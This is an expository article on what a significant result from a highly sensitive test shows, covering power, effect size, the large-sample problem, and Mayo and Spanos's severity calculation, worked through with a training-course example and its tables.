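# What a significant result from a highly sensitive statistical test shows

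## What a significance test reports

A significance test checks a claim about a population, or about any process that generates data, against a sample from it. The claim, called the null hypothesis, is usually that some effect is zero or no greater than a stated value. For example, it might be that a drug does not lengthen sleep, that a fertiliser does not raise yields, or that a set of dice is fair. The researcher works out which results would be rare if the claim were true, and rejects the claim if one of them occurs. Such a result is called "statistically significant". In the 1920s the English statistician Ronald Fisher set out many of the tests used today, and in the 1930s Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson gave them a different theoretical basis.

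In statistics, "significant" means less than it does in ordinary English. Given enough data, a test will almost always reject a false null hypothesis, even one that is false by an amount too small for anyone to care about. The question is what a researcher may conclude when such a highly sensitive test rejects the null hypothesis.

### One test in full

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a training course raises people's scores on some scale. The changes in their scores follow a Normal distribution (the bell curve) with a known standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean, $\mu$. Her null hypothesis is that $\mu$ is at most 0, meaning that the course does nothing or does harm on average. The alternative hypothesis, which she adopts if she rejects the null, is that $\mu$ is greater than 0.

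The discrepancy is the distance between the true $\mu$ and the null value of 0. If the course adds 0.1 points on average, the discrepancy is 0.1. The researcher can't see the discrepancy. She sees only the average change in her sample, and the observed difference is the distance from that average to 0. The psychologist Meehl (1967) pointed out that measurement error and random sampling will generally produce some observed difference between groups' averages. For the same reason, the researcher should expect a sample average other than 0 even if the course has no effect.

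The standard error of the mean measures how far a sample average typically falls from the true mean. Fisher (1925), in *Statistical Methods for Research Workers*, based his treatment of averages on the proposition that if individual values are Normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, the mean of a random sample of $n$ of them is also Normal, with standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, which is the standard error. The training study has 100 people, so its standard error is $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$. If the course does nothing, about two thirds of all such studies will produce an average within 0.1 of zero.

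The researcher now divides the observed difference by the standard error:

$$z = \frac{\bar{x} - 0}{0.1}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the sample average. This ratio is her test statistic, the single number on which the verdict turns. She rejects the null hypothesis if $z$ exceeds 2, which at this sample size means a sample average above 0.2. The figure of 2 is a custom. Fisher called it "a convenient convention" to take twice the standard error as the limit of significance, and noted that this corresponds roughly to a probability of 0.05. His 0.05 counts surprising results in both directions. The training study counts only results above zero, so the probability halves to about 0.025 (0.023, to be more exact). This is the significance level: the probability that the test rejects when $\mu$ is exactly 0. If the course does harm and $\mu$ lies below 0, a rejection is rarer still, so 0.025 is the worst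 case under the null hypothesis.

Suppose the 100 people improve by 0.25 on average. Then $z$ is 2.5 and the researcher rejects the null hypothesis. She can also report the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as hers if the null hypothesis is true. A standard Normal variable exceeds 2.5 about 0.6 per cent of the time, so the p-value is 0.006. An average of 0.2, right on the cut-off, would have given a p-value of 0.023. An average of 0.15 would have given 0.067, and she would not have rejected the null hypothesis.

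People often misread this number as the probability that the course is useless. *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction* (Mayo and Spanos, 2006) warns that a difference significant at the 0.01 level does not give the null hypothesis a probability of 0.01. The number is also not the probability of having rejected the null hypothesis wrongly, although *Statistical Significance Revisited* (Machete, 2026), a recent overview of the debate, describes it that way. That description fits the significance level better, but even the significance level is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis if it is true, and nobody knows whether it is.

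### Errors and power

A researcher can err by rejecting a true null hypothesis (a type I error) or by failing to reject a false one (a type II error). Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, compared weighing these errors to a court deciding whether it is more serious to convict an innocent man or to acquit a guilty one. They thought mathematics could show how to control and minimise the two risks, but left the balance between them to the investigator. The researcher usually fixes the type I risk at a low level and then looks for the test with the smallest type II risk.

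The type II risk depends on how far the true effect is from the null hypothesis. A course that adds half a point is much easier to detect than one that adds a twentieth of a point. Statisticians usually work with the test's power, which is the probability that the test rejects the null hypothesis when a discrepancy of a stated size exists. Power is one minus the type II risk for that discrepancy.

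If the true mean in the training study is 0.1, sample averages scatter around 0.1 with a standard error of 0.1, so the cut-off of 0.2 lies one standard error above the true mean. A Normal variable falls more than one standard deviation above its mean about 16 per cent of the time, so the power against 0.1 is about 0.16. If the true mean is 0.3, the cut-off lies one standard error below it and the power is about 0.84.

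| True mean | Probability that the test rejects (n = 100) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.84 |
| 0.4 | 0.98 |

The test's power against a given mean depends on how many standard errors that mean lies above the null value, whatever the scale of measurement. Mayo and Spanos use a null value of 12, a standard deviation of 2 and 100 observations, so the standard error is 0.2. Their test has power 0.169 against a mean of 12.2, which is again one standard error above the null value. The power would be 0.16 if they had put the cut-off at 2 standard errors instead of 1.96.

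Researchers who skip this calculation can end up with a test that has little chance of finding anything. In *The Use of the Concept of Power in Agricultural Experimentation*, an address to agricultural statisticians, Neyman (1957) considered a treatment that either succeeds or fails on each trial, with the null hypothesis that it succeeds at most half the time. He said typical advice was to use a strict level of about 0.01 and perhaps 15 trials, which means rejecting the null hypothesis if there are 12 or more successes. He calculated that the test's power, its probability of rejecting the null hypothesis, is 0.09 if the true success rate is 60 per cent and 0.297 if it is 70 per cent, and he called this a poor experiment. With 40 trials and a level of about 0.05, the power at a 70 per cent success rate rises to 0.807.

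We also learn less from a failure to reject when a test has low power. *Milk, Tea, and Statistics* quotes Fisher's 1935 statement that an experiment may disprove the null hypothesis but never proves or establishes it. Neyman was a little more permissive. He used "accept" to mean only "abstain from rejecting", and he allowed a decision in a hypothesis's favour only if the test had a large probability, say 0.95 or more, of detecting an appreciable error in it.

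### Effect size

The effect size is the magnitude of an effect, as distinct from its significance. A raw effect size is in the units of measurement, such as points, inches or bushels per acre. A standardised effect size divides the raw figure by the standard deviation of the individual measurements, so that readers can compare studies that used different scales. The best-known version is Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' means divided by their common standard deviation. The one-sample equivalent is the distance of the mean from the null value, divided by the standard deviation. In the training study the standard deviation is 1, so an average improvement of 0.25 points is also an improvement of 0.25 standard deviations. Both kinds of effect size have a true value and an estimate from the sample, which for the raw effect size are the discrepancy and the observed difference.

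Dividing a difference in means by its standard error gives a test statistic, while dividing it by the standard deviation within the groups gives an effect size. The two numbers can be very different. Fisher compared the heights of 1,164 men and 1,456 women and found a difference in means of 4.79 inches with a standard error of 0.103. The difference is over 46 standard errors, so it is overwhelmingly significant. The standard deviation of height within each sex was about 2.6 inches, so Cohen's d is about 1.8. Fisher also estimated the size of the difference as a separate step, placing it "with some confidence" between 4½ and 5 inches.

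### Fisher's tests and Neyman and Pearson's

In the training study, the researcher can compare $z$ with 2 or the p-value with 0.023, and she will reject on the same data either way. But Fisher disagreed for decades with Neyman and Pearson about what a researcher is doing when she applies such a rule.

In Fisher's approach, a significance test measures how badly the data fit the null hypothesis. The researcher reports the observed p-value, and many who follow this practice treat a smaller p-value as a sign of a worse fit. A p-value of 0.0001 is a stronger result than one of 0.02, even though both fall below the customary limit. This type of test needs no explicit alternative hypothesis, so it has no type II error and no power.

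Neyman and Pearson were inclined to think that no test based on probability theory could by itself provide valuable evidence that a particular hypothesis was true or false. They saw a test as a rule of behaviour. Anyone who follows the rule will not be wrong too often "in the long run of experience", because they will reject true hypotheses no more than, say, once in a hundred times and will reject false ones often enough. On this view, the researcher fixes the significance level beforehand and acts on the result, so $z$ values of 2.1 and 6 lead to the same action if both exceed the threshold.

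Neyman and Pearson had a good reason for bringing in the alternative hypothesis, because the significance level alone can't show which of two tests is better. Consider a perverse version of the training study in which the researcher rejects only when the sample average falls within about 0.003 of zero. If $\mu$ is 0, this happens about 2.3 per cent of the time, as often as an average above 0.2, so the perverse test has the same significance level as the sensible one. Yet if the true mean is 0.3, it rejects only about once in 4,000 studies. The reason to prefer the sensible test is its greater power. Neyman and Pearson proved that, for a Normal mean with known standard deviation, rejecting when the sample average is large gives the highest power of any test at the same level against every mean above the null value.

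Fisher never accepted the reinterpretation. In *Statistical Methods and Scientific Induction* (1955), he complained that it turned scientific tests into "some kind of acceptance procedure". He said that phrases such as errors of the second kind and "inductive behavior" had misled mathematicians who had no personal contact with the natural sciences. Neyman (1956) replied that a purely probabilistic theory of tests must include alternative hypotheses and both kinds of error. Pearson wrote that the original heresy had been his own. Mayo, who reposted the exchange in 2018, thinks it misleads modern readers into believing that the two sorts of test are incompatible. She is plainly right about the arithmetic. Most working scientists mix the two, fixing a significance level in advance and also reporting the p-value.

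### What is missing from the report

Whether researchers report significance at a preset level or a p-value, they usually leave out how large a discrepancy the data support. Mulaik, Raju and Harshman (1997) record this as a standing complaint against both styles.

The accept-or-reject rule gives the verdict "reject" for a sample average of 0.21 and for one of 0.6, so a reader who has only the verdict cannot tell them apart. The p-value does distinguish them (0.018 against about one in a billion), but it depends on the ratio of the observed difference to the standard error, and a reader cannot recover either number from the ratio alone. A $z$ of 2 might come from an average of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.1, or from an average of 0.02 in a much larger study with a standard error of 0.01. The p-value calculation also assumes that the discrepancy is zero, so it does not show how often discrepancies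 of 0.1 or 0.3 would produce the same data.

A stricter level does not help with this. Machete reviews a well-known proposal to lower the customary level from 0.05 to 0.005 for claims of new discoveries. At a one-sided level of 0.005, the cut-off in the training study would move from 0.2 to about 0.26, but the output would still be a yes or a no. Reporting an effect size with the p-value helps more, and Mayo and Spanos note that psychology journals often require one. But the reported effect size is normally the observed difference, which is only an estimate. If the sample average is 0.2, the true mean could easily be 0.1, since a mean of 0.1 would produce an average at least that large in about 16 per cent of studies. A claim about the discrepancy requires a further step, such as calculating a confidence limit or assessing severity (how probable a less impressive result would have been if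 the claim were false).

One of Fisher's own examples has all of these gaps. In an experiment by Weldon, 26,306 throws of twelve dice gave an average of 4.0524 dice showing a five or a six, where fair dice would average 4. The standard error is about 0.01, so Fisher put the deviation at nearly 5.2 standard errors, and on that evidence the dice were not fair. The observed difference is about a twentieth of a die per throw, and dividing it by the standard deviation gives a standardised effect of 0.03. Rejecting fairness does not establish why the fives and sixes came up too often, whether through uneven weight, bad throwing or bad counting. Mayo and Spanos make the same point about a test that finds too high a mean concentration of lead in blood, where the rejection would not warrant any specific causal explanation.

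Whether a twentieth of a die matters is a separate question. Neyman observed that a treatment with a success rate of 0.500001 is strictly speaking beneficial but not worth thinking about, and he left the experimenter to make the practical and subjective judgement of where an important advantage begins. After a test rejects the null hypothesis, the researcher still has to find out how large the effect is, what caused it and whether it is big enough to matter.

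## Why large samples make tiny discrepancies significant

Weldon threw his dice 26,306 times, and on average about 0.05 more dice per throw showed a five or six than fair dice would. If he had stopped after 100 throws with the same average, the standard error would have been about 0.16 instead of 0.01. The deviation would then have been a third of a standard error, and nobody would have suspected the dice. The deviation is the same in both cases, but the larger sample gives overwhelming evidence against the hypothesis that the dice are fair.

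The large-sample problem is that smaller and smaller discrepancies become significant as the sample grows, so a reader who knows only that a result is significant can infer less about the size of the discrepancy.

### The shrinking cut-off

The researcher in the training study rejects the null hypothesis when the sample average is more than 2 standard errors above zero. With $n$ people the standard error is $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the cut-off is

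$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With 25 people, the average improvement has to exceed 0.4 points to be significant. With 100 it has to exceed 0.2, with 400 it has to exceed 0.1, and with 10,000 it has to exceed 0.02. Each fourfold increase in the sample halves the cut-off. By the same formula, an average improvement of $d$ is just significant when $n = (2/d)^2$, so an improvement of 0.001 points, which no trainee would notice, reaches significance with 4 million people.

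The power follows from the same arithmetic. If the true mean is $\delta$, the cut-off lies $2 - \delta\sqrt{n}$ standard errors above it, so

$$\text{power} = P(Z > 2 - \delta\sqrt{n})$$

where $Z$ is a standard Normal variable. For any positive $\delta$, however small, $\delta\sqrt{n}$ grows without limit as people are added, and the power approaches 1. If $\delta$ is exactly 0, that term vanishes and the probability of rejection is the same at every sample size.

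| n | Cut-off | Rejects if μ = 0 | if μ = 0.02 | if μ = 0.1 | if μ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| 400 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.50 | >0.99 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.50 | >0.99 | >0.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 0.02 | >0.99 | >0.99 | >0.99 |

Statisticians value consistency in a test, meaning that its power against every fixed discrepancy tends to 1 as the sample grows. This also makes the verdict depend partly on things unrelated to the effect. In *The Test of Significance in Psychological Research*, Bakan (1966) lists five things that determine the probability of rejection: the choice of a one-sided or two-sided test, the significance level, the standard deviation, the discrepancy and the number of observations. The investigator chooses the first two and the last, and Bakan thought that psychologists usually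 chose the number of observations arbitrarily or by convenience.

### False positives

Larger samples don't produce more false positives, meaning rejections of null hypotheses that are true. In the column for $\mu = 0$, the test rejects the true null hypothesis 2.3 per cent of the time whether the sample has 25 people or a million. As the sample grows, the averages cluster more tightly around zero, and the cut-off moves towards zero at the same rate, so the same share of averages falls beyond it.

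A larger sample makes rejections more trustworthy in one respect. Suppose researchers run 1,000 studies, and the treatment does nothing in half of them and adds 0.1 points in the other half. With 100 people in each study, they can expect about 11 rejections where the treatment does nothing and 79 where it works, so about one rejection in eight is a mistake. With 10,000 people in each study, they can still expect about 11 where it does nothing, but all 500 where it works, so about one rejection in 45 is a mistake.

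A larger sample leads to more rejections of the null hypothesis that are correct but trivial. A course that improves scores by 0.02 points will rarely produce a significant result with 100 people, but almost always will with a million. These figures assume that the data are unbiased and the standard error is correct. Real studies often violate both assumptions.

### Fisher, Berkson and the foregone conclusion

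Fisher described the mechanism in 1935 and considered it an advantage. *Revisiting the Large n (Sample Size) Problem* (Spanos, 2023) quotes his remark that a larger experiment is more sensitive and can therefore detect "quantitatively smaller departures from the null hypothesis".

Three years later the American statistician Joseph Berkson used the same fact to criticize the chi-square test, which measures how far observed counts depart from the counts a hypothesis predicts. His example was the hypothesis that a set of measurements follows a Normal curve. He argued that no real measurements follow the curve exactly, so with enough of them (he suggested about 200,000) the p-value will be tiny whatever the subject. Statisticians agree that a large sample is better than a small one. But if they already know the result of the test on a large sample, there seems to be no use in running it on a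 small one, and running it on the large one "is no test at all".

Berkson's argument works for the hypothesis he chose, because nobody believes that real measurements are exactly Normal. It seems to apply less well to the training study, where the null hypothesis covers zero and every negative value of $\mu$. If the course does slight harm, a rejection is less probable with a sample of 200,000 than with a sample of 100. The researcher doesn't know in advance whether the course helps or harms, so she can still learn something from the test.

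According to Spanos, Berkson in 1942 took an example from one of Fisher's own books, in which a test had rejected the claim that some biological measurements lay on a straight line. Berkson thought the graph showed a line as straight as anyone could expect from biological material. Fisher replied that Berkson was setting his subjective impressions against an objective test. The two positions are compatible, since a departure from a straight line can be real but too small to matter. Spanos thinks the example was unfortunate because the test checks an assumption of the statistical model instead of the value of a parameter within it, which let Fisher avoid the broader issue. Spanos says statisticians then put the issue aside until the late 1950s. In 1957 Dennis Lindley showed that a Bayesian analysis can favour a null hypothesis that a large-sample test rejects (the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox),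 and a year later Erich Lehmann proposed lowering the significance level as the sample grows.

### Confidence and sample size

In 1963 the psychologists Robert Rosenthal and John Gaito studied how researchers allow for sample size when they read a p-value. They showed nine members of the psychology faculty at the University of North Dakota, all with doctorates, and ten graduate students 14 p-values from hypothetical studies, with sample sizes of 10 and 100. The subjects rated their confidence in the results from 0 (none) to 5 (extreme).

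The Research's *hypothesis testing and confidence interval Misinterpretations among Psychology researchers and students*, a self-published review of surveys on such misinterpretations, reports that subjects' confidence fell as the p-value rose and dropped steeply just past 0.05. Of the subjects, 84 per cent lost more confidence between 0.05 and 0.10 than between 0.10 and 0.15. They also tended to have more confidence in the same p-value when the sample was larger.

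Bakan found this shocking and asked "how could a group of psychologists be so wrong?" He suspected that they took the p-value as a measure of confidence and a large sample as a further reason for confidence. But the p-value already accounts for sample size. Bakan also knew of editors at reputable journals who had rejected papers with small p-values because the samples were small.

Later studies are mostly consistent with the original result. The Research describes a 1972 study of 51 psychology graduates, who were more confident with a sample of 200 than with one of 20, and a 1986 study of 85 academic psychologists, whose confidence also rose with sample size. But in Jerry Lai's 2010 study of 258 researchers in psychology and medicine, sample size had little influence. This may be partly because Lai compared groups of 15 with groups of 50, a much smaller contrast than the tenfold one in the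 1963 and 1972 studies.

The average ratings also hide differences between individual researchers. *An experimental study of the uses and misuses of null hypothesis significance tests* (Lecoutre, Poitevineau and Lecoutre, 1999) reports a replication with 18 researchers whose average ratings matched the earlier ones. As the p-value rose, ten of them lost confidence quickly at first and then more slowly, and four lost it at a steady rate. The other four had very high confidence below 0.05 and almost none above it, and they largely caused the steep drop in the average.

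Bakan's verdict seems too harsh, because Rosenthal and Gaito asked their subjects to rate their confidence. Mayo (2016), in *Fallacies of Rejection, Nouvelle Cuisine, and assorted New Monsters*, describes the subjects as taking a larger sample to be evidence of a greater discrepancy, but they gave no opinion on magnitude. Someone might reasonably trust a study of 100 people more than a study of 10, perhaps because one odd participant has less influence on the average. Rosenthal and Gaito thought their subjects were allowing, knowingly or not, for type II errors.

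Lecoutre and colleagues report another experiment that gives better evidence that researchers confuse significance with importance. Twenty psychologists and 25 statisticians from the pharmaceutical industry read about an invented trial of a drug against a placebo, with 15 patients in each group. They also read how large an effect experts in the field would consider clinically interesting. When the result was significant, nearly half of the psychologists ignored the experts' criterion.

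### Two fire alarms

If two results are both just significant, the one from the larger sample is evidence of a smaller effect. Mayo compares the test with the larger sample to an alarm that goes off when somebody burns toast, and the test with the smaller sample to one that stays silent until the house is ablaze. A homeowner who is away and learns only that an alarm has gone off should worry more if it was the less sensitive one.

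In the training study, a just-significant average is 0.63 with 10 people, 0.2 with 100 and 0.02 with 10,000, all with the same p-value. A true mean of 0.3 is compatible with the first result because it is only about one standard error below the observed average. The last result practically rules out a true mean of 0.3, which is 28 standard errors above the observed average. Mayo and Spanos propose a measure called severity that quantifies such comparisons.

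Mayo calls the opposite reading, in which the larger sample indicates the greater discrepancy, the fallacy of making mountains out of molehills. She also objects to a passage by the philosophers Colin Howson and Peter Urbach, who argue against the thesis that a rejection deserves more confidence when the test has more power, and who attribute that thesis to the classical theory of testing. Mayo replies that the classical theory always held the reverse. Both sides therefore agree that high power does not strengthen a rejection in this way, but they disagree about whether the classical theory included this claim.

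In the calculation with 1,000 studies, the more powerful tests produced a smaller share of mistakes. That calculation pooled every rejection, including the many that fell far beyond the cut-off, whereas the fire alarm example concerns a result right at the cut-off. The calculation therefore doesn't support the thesis that both sides reject.

The comparison with an alarm is limited because an alarm only rings or stays silent, while the researcher also has the sample average. If 10,000 people improve by an average of 0.5 points, with a standard error of 0.01, the test rejects the null hypothesis and the effect is also large. The researcher knows the size of the improvement far more precisely than she could from a small study. A large sample does no harm if she reports the estimate and its standard error, but readers can be misled if they learn only whether the result was significant.

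In *Too Big to Fail*, Lin, Lucas and Shmueli (2013) surveyed large-sample research on information systems, a field in which the internet has made samples of well over 10,000 common. Many of the papers supported their hypotheses with only a low p-value and the sign of a regression coefficient, which gives the direction of a relationship between two variables. Lin and colleagues recommend several remedies and illustrate them with data on more than 300,000 camera sales on eBay. In a sample of 300,000, a correlation of about 0.004 is significant, though it accounts for less than 0.002 per cent of the variation. A seller who learned only that some feature of a listing had a significant positive relationship with price would not know whether the feature was worth a dollar or a fraction of a cent.

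### Small biases

The standard error measures only random variation. Suppose that familiarity with the format adds 0.02 points to people's scores on the second test in the training study, whether or not the course works. If the course is useless, the sample averages centre on 0.02 instead of 0, and the typical value of $z$ is $0.02\sqrt{n}$. That is 0.2 with 100 people, 2 with 10,000 and 20 with 1,000,000.

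With 100 people the researcher can ignore the bias, because it is a fifth of a standard error and raises the chance of a rejection only from 2 to 4 per cent. With 10,000 people she will reject the null hypothesis half the time, and with a million she will always reject it. Rejecting it is correct, since the average change in scores really is above zero, but she would be wrong to credit the course. A $z$ of 20 rules out chance as an explanation, but it doesn't show whether the course or familiarity with the test caused the change, and a second study with the same design would have the same bias.

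Random assignment removes many biases of this kind. A control group that takes both tests without the course would gain the same 0.02 points, so comparing the two groups would cancel out the gain. But if participants later drop out of the two groups at different rates or for different reasons (differential attrition), the remaining groups are no longer comparable.

In *The Effects of Sample Size on Significance Testing*, an undergraduate thesis at Stanford, Jordan (2022) used data from five studies, with 25 samples of about 1,500 people each, to test whether random assignment to a condition predicted participants' demographic characteristics. Random assignment can't change anyone's age or sex, so the rejection rate should have stayed at the significance level. Using simulated samples of 50 to 5,000, she found that large samples were more likely to give false positives than small ones. Her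 further analyses suggest that weak differential attrition was responsible, and that only tests on large samples could detect it.

A small difference in drop-out rates is enough to do this. Suppose half the participants in each group are women, and 20 per cent of participants drop out, except among men in the treatment group, where 24 per cent do. Women then make up 51.3 per cent of those who finish in the treatment group and 50 per cent of those who finish in the control group. The typical $z$ for this difference is about 0.4 if the study began with 1,000 people and about 3.6 if it began with 100,000. Jordan suggests attrition as an explanation, but another possibility is that the simulated samples came from a fixed pool of participants. Any chance imbalance in the pool would then act like a true discrepancy, and tests on larger samples would detect that more often too.

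### Wrong assumptions and clustered data

The standard error can be wrong. The calculation for the training study assumes that people's changes in score are Normal, independent and drawn from a single distribution. Spanos argues that large samples give more reliable evidence only if such assumptions are approximately valid. When they fail, the true probability of a type I error can be far from the stated level. He cites a case from his earlier work in which a test at the 0.05 level had an actual error probability closer to 0.97.

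A large sample helps with some of these failures. For example, the average of many observations is close to Normal even if the observations themselves are not. A large sample helps much less when the observations depend on one another.

Suppose 10,000 people take the course in 100 classes of 100, and classmates improve by similar amounts because they share an instructor. Let the correlation between two classmates' changes be 0.05, which is low. Each person has 99 classmates, and the correlation with each of them adds to the variance of the overall average. For classes of size $m$ and correlation $\rho$, that variance is

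$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[1 + (m-1)\rho]$$

Here the bracket is $1 + 99 \times 0.05 = 5.95$. The 10,000 observations therefore give only as much precision as $10{,}000/5.95$, or about 1,680, independent ones, and the true standard error is 0.024 instead of 0.01.

A researcher who overlooks the classes will still reject the null hypothesis when the average exceeds 0.02. That threshold is only 0.82 true standard errors above zero, so she will reject a true null hypothesis about 21 per cent of the time instead of 2.3 per cent. Adding more classes of 100 leaves that rate unchanged, but adding more people to the same 100 classes produces more false positives. A million people in 100 classes of 10,000 are equivalent to about 2,000 independent observations, and she would reject a true null hypothesis 46 per cent of the time.

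A researcher who knows about the classes can avoid this by using the right formula. Spanos recommends testing the model's assumptions before relying on the results. But these tests also become more sensitive as the sample grows. With Berkson's 200,000 observations, a researcher would reject a Normal curve even if the departure from it was harmless, so she would again have to judge whether the departure was large enough to matter.

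### Background correlations

In studies without random assignment, small relationships are everywhere. Bakan ran significance tests on data from about 60,000 people across the United States, dividing them by arbitrary criteria such as east or west of the Mississippi, or Maine against the rest of the country. Every test was significant, though some of the differences were quite small. With 60,000 people split into equal halves, a difference of less than two hundredths of a standard deviation is enough for significance.

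Meehl reported something similar in 1967 from a sample of 55,000 Minnesota high-school seniors. Among 45 miscellaneous variables, including birth order, religious preference and interest in woodworking, 91 per cent of the pairs were significantly related. Most of these relationships need no special theory to explain them. Income, region, schooling and family background each influence many traits, so almost any two traits will be at least slightly related.

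Meehl drew from this the paradox that more data tend to make a theory's test harder to pass in physics but easier to pass in psychology. A theory in physics often predicts a particular number, which the physicist uses as the null hypothesis, so better instruments and more data make it easier to detect a departure from the prediction. A psychological theory typically predicts only that one group will score higher than another, and the psychologist's null hypothesis is that they score the same. More data make it easier to reject that null hypothesis and so to claim support for the theory.

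Lykken (1968) argues in *Statistical Significance in Psychological Research* that the null hypothesis is never strictly true, so a large enough study will find a significant difference in one direction or the other. He therefore expects a theory with no merit to predict the right direction, and so pass the test, about half the time. Suppose the true mean is equally likely to be 0.05 or −0.05, for reasons unrelated to the theory. A researcher who predicts a positive effect will get a significant result in that direction about 4 per cent of the time with 100 people and about 50 per cent of the time with 10,000.

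One successful directional prediction in a very large observational study adds little support for a theory. Lykken concludes that most theories need several separate tests. Predicting the size of the difference as well as its direction would be riskier, and if that prediction held in a large sample, it would support the theory more strongly.

### Is every null hypothesis false?

Bakan and Lykken go further than saying that small effects are common. Bakan writes that there is no good reason to expect the null hypothesis to be true in any population. He quotes a 1963 paper by Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage that claimed that in typical applications everyone knows from the outset that it is false. If that were right, type I errors would never happen, and a significance test would only show whether the sample was large enough.

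Mayo replies that although a test with enough data would detect any discrepancy that exists, this does not mean that one always exists. Her logic is sound, but the data from Bakan and Meehl are good evidence that discrepancies are rarely exactly zero for the variables social scientists observe.

A true difference of exactly zero is much more plausible when the supposed cause has no way of acting. Bakan himself gives an example in a footnote. He once pretended that every coin has a spirit, asked the spirit for heads, and threw six heads in a row, which has a probability of 0.016 with a fair coin. The null hypothesis might have been false in the sense that the coin was slightly biased. But if he had compared throws when he asked for heads with throws when he asked for tails, the true difference would surely have been zero, and a larger sample would not have changed that. Jordan's comparison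 was also of this type until people began to drop out.

The claim is even weaker when the null hypothesis covers a range of values, because such a hypothesis may well be true. The course almost certainly doesn't add exactly zero points, but it may well add nothing or do harm, or add no more than 0.1 points. If a null hypothesis like these is true, a larger sample doesn't make it any easier to reject.

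An exact null hypothesis can be false but so close to the truth that the test rejects it about as often as it would if it were true. If the course adds 0.0001 points, a study of 10,000 people will reject the null hypothesis 2.3 per cent of the time, the same rate as if the course added nothing. The researcher would need 400 million people for an even chance of detecting the improvement.

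## How severity is calculated after a rejection

A just-significant result from a small sample is better evidence of a sizeable effect than one from a large sample. Mayo and Spanos quantify this difference by calculating, after the data are collected, how severely each result tests a particular claim, such as that the training course adds more than 0.1 points.

### Two conditions for a severe test

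According to Mayo and Spanos, a claim passes a severe test if the data fit the claim and the test would very probably have given a result that fits it less well if the claim were false. They use the example of a student who gets a high mark in a hard exam. Her mark fits the claim that she has mastered the material, and it is good evidence for that claim because a student who had not mastered most of it would hardly ever do so well. If the exam were so easy that nearly everyone got a high mark, her mark would still fit the claim, but it would be poor evidence.

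The idea of severity comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that observations support a theory only if they result from serious attempts to refute it. He had trouble saying which tests count as severe. *Excursion 2* (2018), a chapter of Mayo's book on severe testing, describes an early version in which the data had to be unavailable when the theory was proposed. That rule excludes the oddity in Mercury's orbit, which is strong evidence for general relativity, because astronomers already knew of it. Popper eventually required data that no existing theory had predicted. He also held that the "requirement of sincerity cannot be formalized", a remark quoted in *Statistical Science and Philosophy of Science* (2014).

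For Mayo and Spanos, severity depends on the probability that the test would have given a result less favourable to the claim if the claim were false, not on whether the researcher sincerely hoped to refute it. They also differ from Popper in inferring the claim when it passes a severe test, and they accept that this is induction. Popper held that surviving severe tests gives a theory a good record, but that this record does not justify relying on the theory in future.

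They keep Popper's view that a test does not show how probable a hypothesis is. *Excursion 2 Tour II (3rd stop)* (2018) notes that he denied that scientists look for highly probable hypotheses and gave universal theories a probability of zero. So a severity of 0.93 for "the course adds more than 0.1 points" measures how well this test, with this result, has probed the claim. It does not mean that the claim is 93 per cent probable.

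### The formula

After a rejection in a one-sided test, the claims of interest have the form "the mean is greater than $m$", where $m$ is any value the researcher chooses. The severity of such a claim is

$$\text{SEV}(\mu > m) = P(T \le z;\ \mu = m)$$

Here $T$ is the test statistic that a repetition of the study would give, $z$ is the value the researcher observed, and the semicolon means "calculated assuming that".

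Suppose again that 100 people improve by 0.25 points on average, with a standard error of 0.1, and the researcher wants to know how severely she has tested the claim that the true mean improvement is greater than 0.1. The result is significant and above zero, so it points in the direction of the claim and meets the condition of fit. For the other condition, she supposes that the claim is false, which means the true mean is 0.1 or less. She uses 0.1 in the calculation because it gives the lowest severity. If the true mean were lower, averages below 0.25 would be more common and the severity would be higher.

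With a true mean of 0.1, sample averages scatter around 0.1, and her average of 0.25 lies 1.5 standard errors above it. A Normal variable falls below that point 93 per cent of the time, so the severity is 0.93. For any $m$, the calculation is

$$\text{SEV}(\mu > m) = P\left(Z \le \frac{\bar{x} - m}{\sigma/\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

where $Z$ is a standard Normal variable. If $m$ is 0, the severity is one minus the p-value, here 0.994. The p-value therefore covers only the weakest claim the researcher might make, that there is some positive discrepancy. The severity falls as she claims more, and it is exactly 0.5 for the claim that the true mean is greater than the observed average.

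Colling and Szűcs (2018) work through a similar example in *Statistical reform and the replication crisis*, using IQ scores, which have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15 in the general population. If 100 people from some group average 103, the result is significant. The claim that the group's true mean is above 101 has a severity of 0.91, but the claim that it is above 103 has a severity of only 0.5. If the group had averaged 105, the severity of "above 103" would also have been 0.91.

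### Severity and sample size

The table below applies the formula to four just-significant results in the training study. The claim in each row is that the course adds more than 0.1 points.

| n | Observed average | Standard error | Distance of average from 0.1, in standard errors | Severity of "mean > 0.1" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.84 |
| 400 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.50 |
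| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.01 | −8 | practically 0 |

All four results have a p-value of 0.023, but the one from 25 people is fairly good evidence that the course adds more than 0.1 points, while the one from 10,000 people is overwhelming evidence that it doesn't. With 10,000 people, a course that added 0.1 points would almost never produce an average as low as 0.02.

Mayo and Spanos give severities for samples of 25, 100 and 400 in an example with a null value of 12 and a standard deviation of 2. They attach these figures to the claim that the mean is greater than 12.1, but the figures roughly fit "greater than 12.2". For 12.1, the severities would be about 0.96, 0.93 and 0.83. These still fall as the sample grows, so the error doesn't undermine their argument.

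Mayo and Spanos let the researcher choose the significance level but change what she infers from a rejection, whereas Lehmann proposed lowering the level as the sample grows. Spanos recommends the severity calculation as a remedy for the large-sample problem.

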